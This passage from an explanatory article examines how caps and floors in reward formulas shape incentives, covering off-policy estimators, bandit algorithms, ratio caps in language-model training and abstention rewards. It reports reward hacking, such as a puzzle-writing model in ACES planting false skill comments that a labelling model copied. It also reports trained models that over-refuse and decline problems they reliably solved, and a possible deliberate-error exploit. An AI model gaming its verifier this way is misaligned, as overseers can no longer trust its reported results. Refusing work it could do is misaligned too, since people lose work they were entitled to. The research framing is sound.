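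Logarithms avoid the problem when gains multiply, as speed-ups do. Under a base-2 logarithm, a fourfold speed-up earns 2, the same total as two successive doublings, each measured against the previous program. But a cap brings back the incentive to split a large gain into steps. If the logarithm is capped at 4, a single 64-fold speed-up earns 4, while three successive fourfold speed-ups earn a total of 6.

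Limiting the total reward for each kind of outcome removes the incentive to split an outcome into parts, provided the verifier recognizes that the parts belong together. Google's engineers try to identify related parts when they merge reports of the same underlying problem. But the agent can then gain by making one kind of outcome look like several.

Dharna and colleagues describe a case of this in ACES, a system that writes programming puzzles. It was meant to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of ten programming skills. One language model wrote the puzzles, and another decided which skills each one required. In a test that started with only three puzzles in the archive, the first model began adding comments that listed skills such as tree traversal as required, even when the code was a simple, unrelated script. The second model copied these skills into its labels, and mislabelled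 puzzles filled most of the archive. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code, without the comments.

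## What do floors fix, and what do they cost?

Designers set floors, or lower limits, in two places. A floor on the frequency in a reward formula keeps the reward from becoming enormous when the formula divides by a tiny number. A floor on the reward itself guarantees an agent something for ordinary or honest work, or ensures it loses nothing when a claim fails.

### Limiting the frequency

If the reward is 1/p or −log p, where p is an outcome's estimated frequency, an outcome that has never occurred has p = 0 and would earn an infinite reward. A designer can keep the reward finite by setting a minimum frequency or adding a small constant to every frequency. The table uses 0.001 for both.

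| Reward | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/p | 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | No limit |
| 1/p, with p at least 0.001 | 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/(p + 0.001) | 2 | 91 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |
| −log p, with p at least 0.001 | 0.69 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

For a 1/p reward, a smallest frequency of 0.001 has the same effect as a cap of 1,000, and adding 0.001 to p gives the smooth curve 1,000x/(x + 1,000) described earlier. These floors therefore share the drawbacks of caps. With the smallest frequency, a one-in-a-million outcome earns no more than a one-in-1,000 outcome, which blind search finds in a thousandth of the attempts. The floor also limits the size of each reward but not the number of rewards, so a model that writes a new string of random letters every time still earns 1,000 each time.

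A constant added to the counts matters less as data accumulate. If a designer adds 1 to the count of each of 100 possible outcomes, then after 900 attempts an outcome that has never occurred has an estimated frequency of 1/1,000 and would earn a reward of 1,000. After 99,900 attempts, it would earn 100,000. The estimate is now more accurate, but a false claim can earn a hundred times as much. Bellemare and colleagues prove that with such constants, pseudo-counts approach the true counts for every state that keeps occurring. Their bonus doesn't grow this way because it depends on the count itself, not on the count's share of all attempts, so it never exceeds 0.5.

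### Learning from logged decisions

Dividing by a probability has an exact justification when a developer wants to learn from records of past decisions. A website might log which advertisement it showed, how likely its system was to choose that one, and whether the visitor clicked. To estimate how a new policy would have performed, the developer multiplies each logged reward by a weight and takes the average:

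weight = new policy's probability of the action ÷ logging system's probability of the action

If the new policy would show an advertisement twice as often as the old system did, each click on it counts twice. The estimate is exactly right when averaged over all the logs the old system might have produced, but it can be badly wrong about rare actions in any one log.

Suppose the system chose an action with probability 0.001, and the action succeeds a tenth of the time, so its true value is 0.1. Suppose also that the action appears once in a log of 1,000 decisions and succeeds. For a policy that always takes this action, that success has a weight of 1,000, so the estimated value is 1,000/1,000, or 1.0. About 9% of logs of this length contain exactly one success from the action, and about 90% contain none and give an estimate of 0.

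A learning algorithm that compares many actions will often pick a lucky one. With 20 rare actions like this, there is an 86% chance that at least one has a success in the log. The algorithm would then choose that action over a common one that really earns 0.5.

Capping weights at 100, which here is the same as setting a minimum logging probability of 0.01, cuts the lucky estimate from 1.0 to 0.1, so the algorithm picks the common action. But the cap also lowers the rare action's average estimate from 0.1 to 0.01. If the rare action were worth 0.9, its average estimate would be only 0.09, and the algorithm would wrongly reject it.

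In *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) call the underlying problem propensity overfitting, where propensity means the probability of choosing an action. Their example has k possible inputs and k possible actions. The right action earns 2, any other earns 1, and the logging system chooses at random. If each logged input occurs only once, a policy that repeats the logged actions gets a weight of k on every entry. When k is 1,000, the policy's estimated value is at least 1,000, although no policy can average more than 2.

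Subtracting 2 from every reward reverses the exploit. The right action now earns 0 and the others earn −1, so a policy can get the best possible estimate, 0, by choosing only actions that don't appear in the log. In both versions, the algorithm raises its estimate by changing the weights, without finding better actions.

Swaminathan and Joachims found the same behaviour in experiments. In one task, a program had to decide which of 22 labels applied to each item. The conventional method already limited the weights and penalized policies whose estimates varied a lot, but it got 17.3 labels wrong per item when every error had a positive loss, which is worse than random guessing. When the researchers shifted the losses below zero, it got 2.2 wrong, compared with 3.4 for the logging system.

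### Dividing by the total weight

Their remedy, the self-normalized estimate, divides the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of log entries. This gives a weighted average of the observed rewards, so it can't fall outside their range. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the policy that repeats the log gets an estimate of about 1, roughly what it earns on those inputs. On the labelling task, the new method got 2.1 labels wrong regardless of how the researchers shifted the losses.

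However, self-normalization doesn't correct an estimate based on a single lucky success. In the earlier example, the rare action has one log entry with a weight of 1,000 and a reward of 1, so the estimate is 1,000/1,000 = 1.0, as before. The method still needs the penalty for uncertain estimates. Without it, the error on the labelling task rose from 2.1 to 3.6, slightly higher than the logging system's error.

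*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) describes self-normalisation as a standard tool whose bias vanishes as the amount of data grows, but favours corrections that the developer adds or subtracts.

### Adding a constant to the probability

Another approach adds a constant γ to the probability before dividing. Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, used it in Exp3-IX, an algorithm for a learner that repeatedly chooses among K actions and sees only the loss from the one it chose. Each round has four steps:

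1. The learner picks an action with probability proportional to that action's current weight.
2. It observes a loss between 0 and 1.
3. It estimates the action's loss as the observed loss divided by p + γ, where p is the probability with which it chose the action. The estimate for every other action is 0.
4. It multiplies the chosen action's weight by e^(−η × estimate), where η sets the speed of learning.

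With 10 actions and a million rounds, Neu's recommended settings are about 0.00068 for η and half that for γ. Suppose the learner picks an action with probability 0.0001 and suffers a loss of 1. Without γ, the estimated loss is 10,000, and the action's weight falls by a factor of almost 900. Including γ reduces the estimate to about 2,300, so the weight falls by a factor of less than 5.

Earlier algorithms kept such estimates under control by forcing the learner to try every action regularly. This puts a floor on the probability itself, so the learner keeps taking worse actions even after it has found the best one. If a learner with 10 actions picks at random 5% of the time, it uses at least 4.5% of its rounds on the nine actions that aren't the best. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes the added constant as "merely pretending to explore", because it changes the estimates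 but not the choices.

Neu proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's total loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best single action by at most

2√(2KT log K) + (√(2KT/log K) + 1) × log(2/δ)

For 10 actions, a million rounds and 99% confidence, the bound is about 29,200, or 0.03 per round. It holds even if the losses change over time in ways the learner can't predict. But it applies to the losses the learner observes, so if a verifier reports a false success as a real one, the learner may settle on the action that fools the verifier while the guarantee still holds.

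The constant shrinks every estimate towards zero. With losses, this makes rarely chosen actions look better than they are, so the learner returns to them. With rewards, it makes those actions look worse than they are, which is safer when the learner has only a fixed log and can't repeat a lucky action to check it.

Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, proved a guarantee for that second case. Unlike most earlier results, it doesn't require the logging system to have chosen every action with some minimum probability. The guarantee is still weak for rare actions. Suppose the algorithm compares 1,000 policies using a million log entries, and the best policy earns 0.5 on average. If the logging system chose that policy's actions half the time, the policy the algorithm picks earns at most about 0.01 less, with 95% confidence. That limit rises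 to about 0.25 if the system chose them 1% of the time, and to about 0.77 at 0.1%, which guarantees nothing because the best policy earns only 0.5.

In the tests, some logging probabilities were as low as 10^−100. The added constant worked well across a wide range of settings, and a minimum probability performed almost identically. Another method, which subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/p, was very sensitive to its settings.

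### Probability ratios in language-model training

Developers of language models face a similar problem. They usually generate answers with one program and train on them with another. Both programs load the same model, but small numerical differences lead them to give the same token different probabilities. To correct for this, the training program can multiply each token's update by the ratio of its own probability to the generating program's, but a few of these ratios are enormous.

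Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in one model. They propose a cap that depends on the token:

cap = 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p)

Here p is the training program's probability for the token. The cap is 2.15 for a token with a probability of 0.5, but only 1.0002 for one with a probability of 0.9999. The second cap is so close to 1 that it would mostly act on rounding errors, so the researchers never let 1 − p fall below 0.005. The table shows how different treatments affected a small Qwen model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

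| Treatment of the ratio | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 28.9% |
| No correction | 31.0% |
| Exact ratio | 32.5% |
| Fixed cap of 2 | 31.4% |
| Fixed cap of 1.13 | 8.9% |
| Cap that depends on the token, with the floor of 0.005 | 34.8% |
| The same cap without the floor | 29.0% |
| The same cap and floor, with small ratios also raised | 6.0% |

The last two rows show that a floor can help or harm depending on where it is applied. The floor inside the formula prevents a numerical fault. A floor that raises small ratios removes almost no variance, because ratios below 1 contribute only 0.04% of it. Raising them also gives too much influence to tokens to which the training program assigns low probability. On a much larger Qwen model, the choice of correction mattered less, with 68.3% for no correction and 69.9% for the new method.

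*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) still uses a fixed cap, set at 2. But in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that capping the ratios made training collapse earlier. They suspect that the cap mostly affects rare tokens, whose ratios vary most, and so weakens what the model learns from them.

The researchers find a similar bias in the usual limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Raising a token from 0.00001 to 0.001 triggers the limit because it is a hundredfold change, even though it moves only about 0.1% of the total probability. Lowering a token from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19% of the total and may not trigger it. When the researchers lifted the limit for tokens with a probability below 0.1, the model learned substantially faster.

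### A minimum payment for ordinary work

A floor on the payment changes which activity is worthwhile. Suppose a real find earns 1,000. A skilled agent finds something in 1% of searches, and each search takes time and effort worth 4, so searching earns 10 − 4 = 6 on average. An unskilled agent never finds anything, but the verifier accepts 3 in 1,000 of its fakes. Faking takes no time or effort, so it earns 3 on average. The table shows what each agent does best at three levels of guaranteed pay for ordinary work.

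| Pay for ordinary work | Skilled agent | Unskilled agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches, earning 6 | Fakes, earning 3 |
| 4 | Searches, earning 6 | Does ordinary work, earning 4 |
| 8 | Does ordinary work, earning 8 | Does ordinary work, earning 8 |

A minimum between 3 and 6 stops the faking without stopping the search. In general, it must satisfy

f × prize < minimum < q × prize − c

where f is the chance that a fake succeeds, q is the chance that a search succeeds, and c is the cost of a search. If the verifier accepted 6 fakes in 1,000, no minimum would work. If the prize rose to 10,000, faking would earn 30, so the minimum would have to rise tenfold too.

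This assumes that honest searchers make no false claims. In the earlier example, where searching for a one-in-10,000 event also sets off false alarms, real finds and errors together earn 11 per attempt. A minimum above 11 would end both the errors and the real finds.

A sponsor could also pay the minimum to people who search honestly and find nothing. With a minimum of 8, searching would then earn the skilled agent about 13.9, so the agent would keep searching. But the sponsor would need evidence that a search took place, or unskilled agents could collect 8 for doing nothing.

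### Paying a model to admit that it doesn't know

Rewarding a language model for declining to answer gives it a floor, a minimum reward it can always get by declining. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a fixed reward between 0 and 1 for stopping early and adjusts its size to control how often the model stops. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a reward of 0.3 for stopping makes an attempt worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

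A developer can instead give 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than saying "I don't know" if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% when λ is 1 and 90% when λ is 9. But trained models don't always apply this threshold to each question separately.

Bottman and Oblomkov, whose bug experiments included a guaranteed reward of 0.3 for the answer "correct", tested this rule on school mathematics. Their model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so answering everything breaks even at a penalty λ of 2.34. At smaller penalties, the trained model kept answering, even on most problems where its chance of success was too low to justify it. At four times the break-even penalty, it declined at least 99% of the problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training,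 even though answering those would almost certainly have earned more reward than declining.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) also finds that trained models drift towards never answering and recover extremely slowly. A model that almost never answers gets few rewards that could teach it to answer again.

*TIAR* (2026) objects to using the same threshold for every question. It varies the reward for declining with the model's success on the question, from −1 if every attempt succeeds to 1 if every attempt fails. This could create a new exploit. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1, a model that gets a question right 70% of the time earns an average of 0.4 over eight attempts. One deliberate error and seven refusals would average 0.75, because the only attempt failed and each refusal would therefore earn 1. Group-relative training should discourage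 this, because the deliberate error scores below the group's average.

That comparison with the average also means that a floor added to every reward has no effect under GRPO. Adding 0.3 to every reward raises the average by 0.3 and leaves every advantage unchanged. The floor matters only if some answers get it and others don't.

### When failure costs nothing

If a failed claim carries no penalty, the agent has no reason to stop trying. With a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, an agent that submits 1,000 worthless claims has a 63% chance that the verifier accepts at least one. After 5,000 claims, the chance is over 99%. A penalty for each rejected claim can make this unprofitable, just as a deposit can for bug reports. With a prize of 10,000, the penalty must be just above 10. It should apply to false claims, not to unsuccessful searches. An honest agent looking for a one-in-10,000 event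 earns an average of 1 per attempt from real finds, so a charge of 10 for each attempt that finds nothing would end the search.

Even a high trial cost may not deter a company from testing a drug it knows doesn't work. In an example from *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and the regulator's test wrongly passes 5% of ineffective drugs. A trial of an ineffective drug therefore brings in $50 million on average. If companies test 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, at least half of the approved drugs will be ineffective.

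At these prices, the regulator could deter such trials by lowering the error rate below 1%, but a stricter test also rejects more drugs that work. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) studies how a regulator should balance approving drugs that don't work against rejecting drugs that do, when companies decide whether to take part. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026), the company must accept the cost and the payment rule before it collects any data, so it can't wait for a lucky result and then enter.

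An agent that shares in gains but not in losses can also profit by taking risks with other people's money. Suppose a fund manager with no skill keeps 20% of any profit on $100 million. The manager makes a bet with a 90% chance of gaining $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $90 million. The bet breaks even on average, but the manager expects to earn $1.8 million from it and looks successful 90% of the time. Foster and Young (2008) prove in *The Hedge Fund Game* that unskilled managers can exploit any fee structure that has no penalty for poor performance.

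Penalties reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Foster and Young show in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that unskilled managers can still capture a sizable share of the fees meant for skilled ones, even when investors delay payment, take back earlier bonuses or charge them for losses.
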